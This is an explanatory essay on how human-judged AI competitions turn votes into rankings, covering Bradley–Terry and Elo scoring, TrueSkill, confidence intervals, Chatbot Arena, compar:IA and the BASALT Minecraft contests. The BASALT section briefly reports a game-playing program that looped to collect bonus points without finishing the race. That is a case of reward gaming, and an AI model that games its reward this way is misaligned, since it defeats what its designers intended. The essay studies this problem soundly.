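# Designing human-judged AI competitions for tasks with no ground-truth score

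## How human judgments are turned into a ranking

In a human-judged AI competition, people decide which AI system did a task best because no answer key exists. Researchers and companies run such contests for chatbots, synthetic voices, image generators and programs that play open-ended video games. People judge the systems' outputs, and a statistical procedure turns their verdicts into a ranked list. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) note in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that these lists increasingly shape which models people adopt, and that readers often treat them as stable estimates of skill.

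An *entry* is an AI system in the contest. A *judge* is a person who compares or scores outputs, and an *item* is one prompt, task or game world on which judges compare the entries.

A task has a ground-truth score when anyone can work out the result by applying a rule to the output, as in a spelling test. A village cake competition has no such score, because weighing the cakes and checking the ingredients doesn't settle which cake is best, and two honest judges can disagree without either being mistaken. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI task of the same kind, in which a program playing the video game Minecraft must build a waterfall and take a picture of it. Software can check that water is falling, but a rule for a good picture is much harder to write. The organisers of the BASALT contests, which set this task, therefore showed people two videos and asked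 which player had done better.

An organiser has to decide six things: the items, the judges, the question to ask them, which systems to pair, how to combine the verdicts, and what to claim from the result. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, shows one way to settle all six. Each judge received 150 randomly chosen sentences. For each sentence, the judge saw the text, listened to two recordings labelled only Model A and Model B, and picked one of four answers: A, B, both good or both bad. The software locked that answer before showing six narrower questions about the same pair, so that judges could not revise their first reaction to fit their later reasons. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the overall verdicts and called one system strictly better than another only if their uncertainty ranges did not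 overlap.

Each of those choices has alternatives. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, lets visitors type their own prompts, so its judges supply the items. BASALT's organisers fixed the game worlds in advance and paid the judges. They also asked the judges which player was more human-like, which is not necessarily the player who did the task better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that pairwise comparisons must link every entry to every other, directly or through a chain of opponents. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, no method can rank A against C.

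What to claim from the ranking is probably the choice that organisers most often make by accident. The votes directly support only the claim that these judges, answering this question about these items, preferred one entry's output more often than another's. Claiming that the entry is more useful in general, or closer to what people want from AI, requires further evidence.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

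Marks out of ten are hard to compare because one judge may give a seven where another gives a five, and a single judge's standard may drift over an afternoon. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks visitors only which of two answers is better, on the grounds that so many different voters could not be expected to apply one grading standard.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments testing whether marks are always at least as good to collect as comparisons. Marks seem to have the advantage because a mark from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison without ties has only two possible outcomes. Marks can also be converted into comparisons afterwards, but a single comparison can't be converted into marks. Each experiment had 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small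 paid tasks, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose between two items in a pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
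| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on both measures in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things by a different and easier process than scoring each and subtracting, so comparisons derived from scores carry noise that direct comparisons don't. The taglines and the search results had no true answer, so "error" for those tasks means how often participants disagreed with one another. The tagline task, which comes closest to judging a piece of writing, showed the smallest gain in accuracy.

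A more recent experiment found the opposite on that last point. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three genres. The specialists rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared them in pairs. Agreement among them, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. The specialists made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that comparisons were faster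 than ratings and more consistent between judges.

The evidence favours having judges compare entries rather than mark them individually, provided the comparisons are accurate enough. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that, because each comparison carries less information than a mark, comparing gives better final estimates only when its error rate is low enough. They advise a small trial on items whose answers the organiser already knows. A contest without ground truth has few such items, so the nearest substitute is perhaps to try both formats on a small sample and see which produces more agreement among judges.

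Comparing also throws something away, which is whether either output was any good. A "both bad" button recovers part of it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Once the votes are in, most contests of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry a single number, its score. If entry A has score a and entry B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

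If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds of beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, these odds equal e^(a − b), where a and b are the scores of A and B. Adding a fixed amount to the gap between the scores therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds of A beating B are 60/40 = 1.5, so the gap between their scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The gap between B and C is the same, so A leads C by about 0.811. The odds of A beating C are therefore 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and A's predicted share of the votes is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

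Leaderboards usually borrow the Elo scale from chess, because few readers want to see a score like 0.811. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that a 400-point lead on that scale means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry gap by 400 / ln 10, roughly 173.7, converts it to Elo points. Each gap of 0.405 becomes 70 points, so if the organiser sets C at 1000, B stands at 1070 and A at 1141. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, 100 points means 64%, and 200 points means 76%.

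Real votes are rarely this consistent. The software searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The central assumption is that one score per entry determines the odds in every match-up. Suppose judges now also compare A with C a hundred times and split 50–50. No three scores can reproduce that split along with the 60% wins for A over B and B over C. The best fit gives A 53% against B, B 53% against C, and A 57% against C. These percentages differ from the observed votes for every pair and match only the total number of votes each entry won.

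Such departures are common. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chatbot votes, and statistically rejected it on all of them. On most of these datasets, though, ratings that give each competitor a single number still predicted results at least as well as more elaborate systems.

### Why one fit replaced game-by-game updates

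The name "Elo" covers both a scale and a rule for updating ratings, and a leaderboard can keep the scale while dropping the rule. Chatbot Arena did exactly that in 2023. Under the updating rule, each result moves both ratings at once:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K sets how much one game can change a rating. With K at 32, a common value for chess novices, if two entries both start at 1000, the winner of their first game moves to 1016 and the loser to 984.

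Under this rule, the order of votes affects the ratings. If A wins that first game and B wins a second, A gains 16 points and then loses 17.5, because it was the slight favourite in the second game. A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If the order is reversed, A finishes ahead. A three-point gap is trivial, but Boubdir and colleagues found that order effects can persist over many games. They simulated 1,000 games between two entries, reshuffled the same results into different orders, and recomputed the ratings each time. When the stronger entry's true win rate was near one half, ratings from any single order were unstable, and larger values of K made them worse. Averaging over at least 100 reshuffles made the ratings stable.

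Elo ratings depend on the order of games, which suits chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. A language model with fixed weights does not change in this way. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, explained its switch to a Bradley–Terry model in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). It had the complete history of votes and most of its entries did not change, so it could fit the model to all the votes at once and ignore their order. LMSYS had already been averaging ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, so the average ratings hardly moved. The main gain was a better estimate of the uncertainty, which the old method had overstated.

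Fitting all the votes at once requires each entry to stay the same, but companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. When LMSYS separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously pooled, the older one scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, which corresponds to the older version winning about 57% of votes between them. LMSYS could not rule out that its visitors had changed in the meantime rather than the model. It is better for an organiser to pin each version and rank it separately.

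Uneven sampling is also a problem. University of Michigan researchers found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and warned that a newcomer could otherwise look stronger than it is (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Chiang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, so that the pairs it shows most often do not dominate the fit.

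### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so organisers have to decide how to count them. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for both sides. This is easy to do, but it affects the scores more than one might expect. If 40 of 100 judges prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie, splitting the ties gives 60 to 40, a lead of 70 Elo points for A. Discarding them gives 40 to 20, a lead of 120. Both figures are valid, but the larger one describes only the judges who saw a difference, and an organiser who publishes it should say so. A third option is to extend Bradley–Terry to give ties their own probability, which Zhao and colleagues did as a check on their main method.

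Splitting a tie treats it as evidence that two entries are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that ties usually show this. A strong chatbot and a weak one can tie simply because the question is easy, such as naming the capital of France. On three sets of real votes, ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. All four rating systems predicted outcomes 1–3% better, in relative terms, when they did not update ratings after ties. The gain is modest, so splitting ties does little harm. It seems more important to record ties separately, distinguishing "both good" from "both bad", so that others can refit the data under a different rule.

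### What a confidence interval on a score means

The same judge pool might split 60–40 on Monday and 55–45 on Tuesday by chance alone. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the score that allows for this variation. If the organiser collected the votes again many times and computed an interval from each collection, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would produce.

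The intervals in the worked example are wide. A's 70-point lead over B, based on 100 votes, has an interval from about 1 point to 140, which is barely enough to conclude that A is ahead. A's 141-point lead over C has a wider interval, from 43 to 239, because it combines the uncertainty of the A–B and B–C comparisons. A's predicted 69% win rate against C has an interval from 56% to 80%.

The bootstrap is one way to obtain such intervals. The analyst draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then refits the model, and does this many times. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* used 500 rounds. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, now computes its intervals directly from a formula and has published the code as *Arena-Rank*. In the example that accompanies the code, the leading model scores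 1124, with an interval from 1118 to 1131. The runner-up, which has fewer votes, scores 1098, with an interval from 1082 to 1114. The two intervals do not overlap, so the lead is reasonably secure.

The order below the leader is much less certain. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's place on the list. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. By this rule, the runner-up in that ten-model example could rank anywhere from second to sixth. Models that the data cannot reliably separate this way form a *rank cluster*. The rule is cautious, since two intervals can overlap a little even when a direct test of the difference would find one model ahead.

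The interval reflects only random variation in which votes were collected. If the judges were careless, or the items favoured one entry, more votes would narrow the interval but leave the score just as distorted.

### TrueSkill

The BASALT contests used another method, TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* represents each player's skill as a bell curve, centered on the best estimate and wider when the estimate is less certain. The method treats a player's performance in one game as skill plus luck. The better performance wins, unless the two are within a small margin of each other, in which case the game is a draw. After each game, the method updates both players' curves using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

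A new entry starts with a best guess of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, which puts its real skill between about 8 and 42. The documentation for TrueSkill, a software package that implements the method, gives the example of a game between two newcomers. The winner's guess rises to 29.40, the loser's falls to 20.60, and the uncertainty of both shrinks to 7.17. If they had drawn, both guesses would have stayed at 25 and the uncertainty would have shrunk further, to 6.46, because a draw suggests the two are close in skill, while a win shows only that one is probably better. An entry with a lead of 4.17 wins about 76% of the time, much like one with a 200-point lead on the Elo scale.

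The uncertainty determines how far each result moves a rating. If a newcomer beats an established entry whose best guess is also 25 but whose uncertainty has shrunk to 2, the same formulas raise the newcomer by 5.6 points and lower its opponent by only 0.3. Herbrich and colleagues also use the uncertainty to rank players cautiously, sorting them by the best guess minus three times the uncertainty so that nobody reaches the top of the table on one lucky win. This gives 0 for a newcomer, 7.9 for the winner of that first game and −0.9 for the loser. TrueSkill's starting belief also helps in small contests, where an entry may win all its votes. A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives such an entry no finite score, because a higher score always fits better, but the starting belief keeps the score within reason.

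TrueSkill processes games one at a time, as Elo does. Its standard settings add a little uncertainty before each game to allow for changes in human players' skill, but an organiser ranking frozen AI systems can set that addition to zero. Like Bradley–Terry, TrueSkill assumes that a single number can describe each competitor's skill. Its model of skill differs mainly in using a bell curve instead of a logistic curve.

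### Scores belong to the group that produced them

Adding 500 to every Bradley–Terry score on the Elo scale changes no predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The zero point is therefore a choice. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set one model's score to 0, while public leaderboards usually pick a base that gives friendlier numbers. A chatbot's score of 1141 on one site can't be compared with another chatbot's 1100 on a second site unless some entries appear on both and the judges and items are comparable. A high score also doesn't mean the work is good, since the best of ten bad poems can still score well above the other nine.

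To make the scores more meaningful, an organiser has to bring in information from outside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tied their comparison scores to a 1-to-5 marking scale, using the paintings whose marks their specialists closely agreed on as anchors. Two fitting methods then gave scores that differed by 0.157 of a mark on average, compared with 0.282 without the anchors. The scale still reflects only those specialists' judgments, but a 4 for a landscape now means roughly the same as a 4 for a flower painting. An easier option is to include competitors whose level everyone understands. Milani and colleagues' leaderboard includes two skilled human players and a program that acts at random, so readers can see how far the best AI entry is from each.

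## The case for open voting by the public

The founders of Chatbot Arena opened it to the public, so anyone can ask anything and vote on the answers. The company behind the site, then called LMArena, argued in June 2025 that human preferences are subjective and diverse, so "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress."

Most ordinary AI tests use a fixed list of questions with known answers, which makes them cheap to run and repeatable. The founders' technical objection is that developers may train on the list, deliberately or not, once it is public, and a model can then score well by recalling answers. Chiang and colleagues add that these lists rarely contain open-ended requests, and propose continuously collecting new questions from the people who want the answers.

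Most of the prompts in Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* were new. The study covers 355,575 battles (a battle is one conversation put to two models) from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day, and under 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark. The analysts used software to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair as duplicates if the score reached 0.7, a threshold they picked by reading examples. A stricter or looser definition of a duplicate would change the 75%. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Visitors also kept reusing well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", especially when a new model came out, and developers can prepare for those.

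Developers can still learn what voters like, even when fresh prompts stop them from memorising answers. In October 2026, Arena described a training method that uses 5 million of its users' votes together with written criteria. The method lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. That may well be a real improvement, since people did prefer the pictures.

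Open voting also lets people judge their own tasks. Someone who asks for a packing list for their own holiday knows whether the answer helped, while a hired judge has to guess what the traveller wanted. The tasks are also varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest held only about 1% of them. Variety matters because the gap between two models depends on the topic. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b, an open model, 97% of the time on programming games in Python and only 53% of the time on film recommendations. An organiser who wrote mostly film questions would conclude that the two models were nearly equal.

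Open voting can also collect more judgments than most organisers could pay for. The site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Angelopoulos also makes a political argument, likening the site to a democracy in which "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people."

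### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor asks for a wedding toast for a shy brother. The site picks two models, sends the request to both and shows the answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote straight away or keep chatting with both, although the average conversation in the early data lasted only 1.3 turns. The visitor can vote that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad.

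Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast by people who can see the names never count towards the ranking, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing the names of models or AI companies. The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry fit, which may also include terms for features such as answer length and formatting.

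Arena now also collects votes from people who did not come to vote. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models since March 2026. These votes have counted since May. They are useful because they come from longer and harder conversations, but Arena's staff found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

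Arena corrected each bias by adding a term for it to the fit. For example, if the left-hand answer wins 55% of votes between equally good models, the fit can attribute the 55-to-45 odds to position without changing the models' scores. Any organiser can do the same if the software records which side each answer was on.

### Choosing which pairs to show

With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and showing them all equally often wastes votes on pairs whose result is already clear. Chiang and colleagues instead set the chance of showing a pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about it:

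chance of showing a pair ∝ √(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and V measures how variable its results are. The first term is the current uncertainty and the second is the uncertainty after one more vote. If two pairs have equally variable results but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the rule shows the first about eight times as often.

The researchers tested this rule on votes simulated from scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, random selection needed 6,800 votes and the rule needed 4,400. To estimate the models' overall scores, which are what a leaderboard publishes, random selection needed 17,200 and the rule needed 16,400. Random selection therefore needs only about 5% more votes for the purpose most organisers care about. A small contest can probably do without the rule, especially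 since the rule samples pairs unevenly, which has to be corrected in the fit.

Visitors to a public site want good answers, so statistical efficiency isn't the only consideration. Arena said in its 2025 reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

### Intervals that allow for a wrong model

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a Bradley–Terry score assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. This is a poor assumption, since Tang, Wang and Jin rejected the model on every dataset they tried. Chiang and colleagues therefore use sandwich standard errors, whose formula multiplies three matrices. The outer two describe how sharply the quality of the fit changes as the scores change, and the middle one measures how far the real votes scatter around the fitted predictions. With many votes, the resulting intervals are valid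 for the best-fitting scores even if the model is wrong.

The researchers considered bootstrap confidence intervals but chose sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. On simulated votes with known scores, the sandwich intervals contained those scores about as often as they should.

Turning intervals into ranks raises a further problem, because a model's rank depends on every model's score. If a leaderboard has 100 models, each with a 95% interval, on average about five of those intervals will miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by widening the intervals until they all contain the true scores at once with the stated probability. They publish both the original and corrected intervals because the corrected ones are very conservative.

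### Screening unusual voters

An open site will attract people who vote carelessly or maliciously. The founders' first defence is to compare each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. Suppose 20 of the last 99 voters preferred the weaker of two models, and a new visitor prefers it too. The test gives that vote a value of (20 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.21, roughly the chance that an ordinary voter would do the same. It then sums −2 ln(value) over the visitor's votes and flags the visitor if the total exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of votes.

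Each vote like the one above adds 3.12. After ten such votes the total is 31.2, below the threshold of 35.0, so the visitor passes. After twenty it is 62.4, above the threshold of 60.4, so the test flags the visitor. The test runs at five randomly chosen points in a visitor's first 100 votes, so that a cheat can't time their behaviour around it. An organiser copying the method should run it in both directions, because the published formula counts only votes for the second model in each pair as surprising.

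Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 people. They had identified 25 of them by hand as bad voters, who typed gibberish or sent "hi" a hundred times, and the other 25 looked normal. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 bad voters, mostly people who misbehaved only some of the time. So the test rarely flags normal voters, but it is a weak filter, and the bad voters in this trial were careless rather than determined to rig the result.

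### Whether the crowd agrees with experts

The founders' most direct evidence for the quality of public votes is a comparison with experts. They had graduate students at UC Berkeley rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model was which, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

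| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

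Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors agreed with the second expert more often than the two experts agreed with each other, a good result for untrained volunteers. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors did clearly worse than the experts. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no right answer, and most of the visitors' shortfall to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

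Visitors and experts picked the same winner in both match-ups, but the visitors gave it a smaller lead. Against Llama-2-13B, the visitors' win rate corresponds to a lead of about 254 Elo points, while the experts' win rates correspond to leads of 370 and 329. If about 18% of visitors voted at random, that would be enough to explain the difference. Random votes are fairly harmless, because they narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. Bias is more serious. If visitors tend to miss mistakes in confident, well-formatted answers, models that write that way will score higher than they should.

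This check is also easy because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than both opponents, while most leaderboard disputes concern models that are nearly level. A fairer test would have experts judge a sample of battles between closely ranked models, and an organiser who relies on volunteers should probably budget for one.

### Arena as a business

The student project became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. It sells a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other firms detailed results from its users' votes and conversations. Angelopoulos reported in June 2026 that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that revenue had more than tripled since December, and that customers pay for what they use rather than a recurring fee. Constantin counted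 more than 10 million blind comparisons, far below the company's 82 million votes. Angelopoulos did not say how many of the 82 million were anonymous votes, the kind that counts towards the ranking.

Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Rebecca Bellan raised this conflict of interest with two of the founders in *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a TechCrunch podcast episode from March 2026, asking how a benchmark can be neutral if the companies on it are also paying for it.

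Arena's answer is a promise and a set of rules. When it raised its first $100 million in May 2025, LMArena pledged that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust or great science." It says every developer can test models on the same terms. The current leaderboard policy, which Arena (2026) updated in April, requires a developer that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can be retested.

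These rules are worth having, and outsiders can check part of the process because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. But Arena still has an incentive to favour customers that pay by use, since they can easily buy less if they dislike their treatment. Money is also not the only reason to worry about favouritism. In April 2025, five months before the paid service existed, *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised the private testing of unreleased variants.

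### Ranking agents without paired votes

Pairwise voting works best when a person can read both outputs in a minute or two. It works badly for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as building a website or analysing a set of files. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate agent leaderboard, on which each user works with one agent at a time (Arena, 2026). In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%.

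The first version combined five signals. Three came from the user: whether they clicked approve or disapprove at the end, whether they praised the agent more often than they complained, and whether they accepted its fix after correcting it. The other two, taken from the computer's log, were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist.

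Arena has no second output to compare, so it assigns a model to each session at random. Differences in average results should then come from the models rather than from their users or tasks. A model's score on a signal is its average result minus the average over an equal mix of all the models. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and 62% of the equal mix's, that model scores +8 points. Arena averages each model's scores across the signals to get the headline ranking, giving more weight to recent sessions.

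In a paired vote, the voter decides what "better" means, but here Arena's staff decide, and they have already revised the scoring several times. The original score for responding to corrections covered only what happened after a user complained, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit for avoiding them. Arena rewrote that score in September 2026. In October it replaced its measure of recovery from failed commands with one that counts failures per command, and began using an AI judge to decide which failures were the agent's fault. Arena noted that many models' standings changed as a result. It made another revision on 18 November.

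Each change seems reasonable, but an agent's rank now depends on definitions that few readers will look up. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists other additions from 2026, including a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. Arena seems to accept that votes alone leave out some of what its users and customers need to know.

### A public arena without customers

The French government, which has no commercial interest in the result, runs a similar site. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital affairs directorate opened in October 2024, mainly to collect data in French. By February 2026 the site offered 104 models and had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in a large dataset from Chatbot Arena's founders.

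The procedure closely follows Chatbot Arena's, and the first version of the site used its code. Visitors need no account, and they can react to individual messages as well as vote. When the site reveals the models, it also shows an estimate of the energy each answer used. Since November 2025 it has published a weekly Bradley–Terry ranking based on the votes and reactions. The team publishes the conversations and votes after removing conversations that seem to contain personal data, about 5% of the total.

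Termignon and colleagues are much more modest about their ranking than Arena is about its own. They call the positions in their ranking "indicative rather than definitive" and say its main role is to explore and educate. Their reasons include who votes, but several are technical. Proprietary models usually came with built-in instructions while open models at first had none, which may have put the open models at a disadvantage. Some companies that host open models may also run compressed versions without saying so. An organiser can avoid both problems by fixing the instructions and recording exactly which version of each model answered.

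compar:IA removes the conflict of interest, but most of its other weaknesses are the same as Arena's. They seem to come from letting anyone vote on anything, whoever runs the site.

### What open voting gives up

An organiser of an open vote doesn't know who the judges are. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Termignon and colleagues collect no information on age, job or education, so they can't reweight the votes to match the French population. They suspect their visitors are unusually interested in technology, and many also come through schools. Angelopoulos's comparison with democracy fails here because an election has a list of voters and gives each of them one vote, while Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like.

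The organiser also loses control of the questions, and the mix of questions helps to decide who wins. In one sample of 2025 votes, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classed 37% of prompts as hard, 12% as creative writing and 7% as maths. Some kinds of work hardly appear at all. Lawyers and doctors, for example, have good reason to keep their real cases off compar:IA, which may publish whatever people type. Visitors to a site built for comparing models may also ask short test questions instead of doing real work, which weakens the claim that they are judging their own tasks. Filtering the votes by topic helps only if enough people asked about that topic.

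The organiser also cannot make voters read carefully. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some visitors vote without reading both answers, and that this favours long, confident or emoji-filled answers. An open site could ask for a reason with each vote or set a minimum reading time, but either would drive away some of the volunteers it needs to collect votes at scale.

Even careful voters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The same people became harsher, so new visitors can't fully explain the rise. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

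That is good evidence for ranking by comparison, since the public's standards rose but the order didn't change. It also means that organisers can't use the "both are bad" button to track quality from one month to the next unless they correct for the drift. Chen and colleagues found that organisers can do this easily by keeping some unchanged models in the contest and using the verdicts on them to estimate how much harsher voters have become. Correcting each model with estimates from other models' battles cut the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

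## The case for fixed tasks and recruited judges: the BASALT contests in Minecraft

An open vote leaves the organiser with little control over who judges or what they judge. The BASALT contests, held at the AI research conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, controlled both. The organisers wrote four tasks for programs that play Minecraft, ran every entry in the same game worlds, and paid people to compare the resulting videos. They collected only a few thousand judgments a year, but they knew what each judge had seen.

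### Why the contest had no reward function

Programs that learn to play games usually do so by trial and error, guided by a reward function, which is a formula that awards points for what the program does. Writing a good one is harder than it looks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found that it could go round in a loop collecting bonus points forever, so it scored very well and never finished the race. (Rohin Shah, who led the contest, is not the Shah of the experiments on comparing and scoring.)

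AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about the same mistake in more serious settings. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that AI systems treat the goal they are given as certain, although the people who wrote it have usually got something wrong. In the contest proposal's example, Alice asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out, but nobody can list in advance every order that an assistant should question.

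The proposal's solution is to learn from human feedback, which can be a demonstration of the task, a comparison of two attempts or a correction. A reward function is at most one more piece of evidence about what people want. Seven members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, helped launch the contest, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021).

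The BASALT organizers wanted a new contest because programs could do well on existing tests without being told the goal. In many Atari games, a program that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so even programs driven only by curiosity, with no reward, score highly. In a simulated hopping task, a program that received the same reward at every moment still reached about a third of an expert's score, because the task consisted mostly of staying upright. Minecraft has no such built-in goal, and people use it to build, farm, explore or fight.

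This choice requires human judges. If the organisers could write a formula that ranked the entries correctly, teams could train their programs on that formula, and the programs would not need to learn from people. Shah and colleagues call human judging an "unavoidable evil". They concede that a second set of judges would not give exactly the same scores, and that judges may care about the wrong things. The second problem did not worry them much, since each team's job was to please these judges. That rule is reasonable for a contest, but it limits what a win can prove. The proposal accepts that a real application would need evidence that the judges' preferences reflect something of value.

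### The four tasks

The instructions changed little between the two years. The table follows the 2022 version, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. The last column gives the average time experienced human players took in the contest's demonstration videos.

| Task | Start | Goal | Time limit | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
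| Find a cave | Grassy plains | Find a natural cave without digging down to it, and stop inside | 3 min | 1 min |
| Make a waterfall | Mountains, with a bucket of water | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 min | 1 min 24 s |
| Pen animals | Village, with fences, gates and animal food | Build a pen next to a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | 5 min | 1 min 59 s |
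| Build a village house | Village, with building materials | Build a house in the village's style, in a suitable place, and show it from all sides | 12 min | 6 min 31 s |

In both village tasks the player also had to avoid harming the village, for example by damaging houses or taking animals from existing pens.

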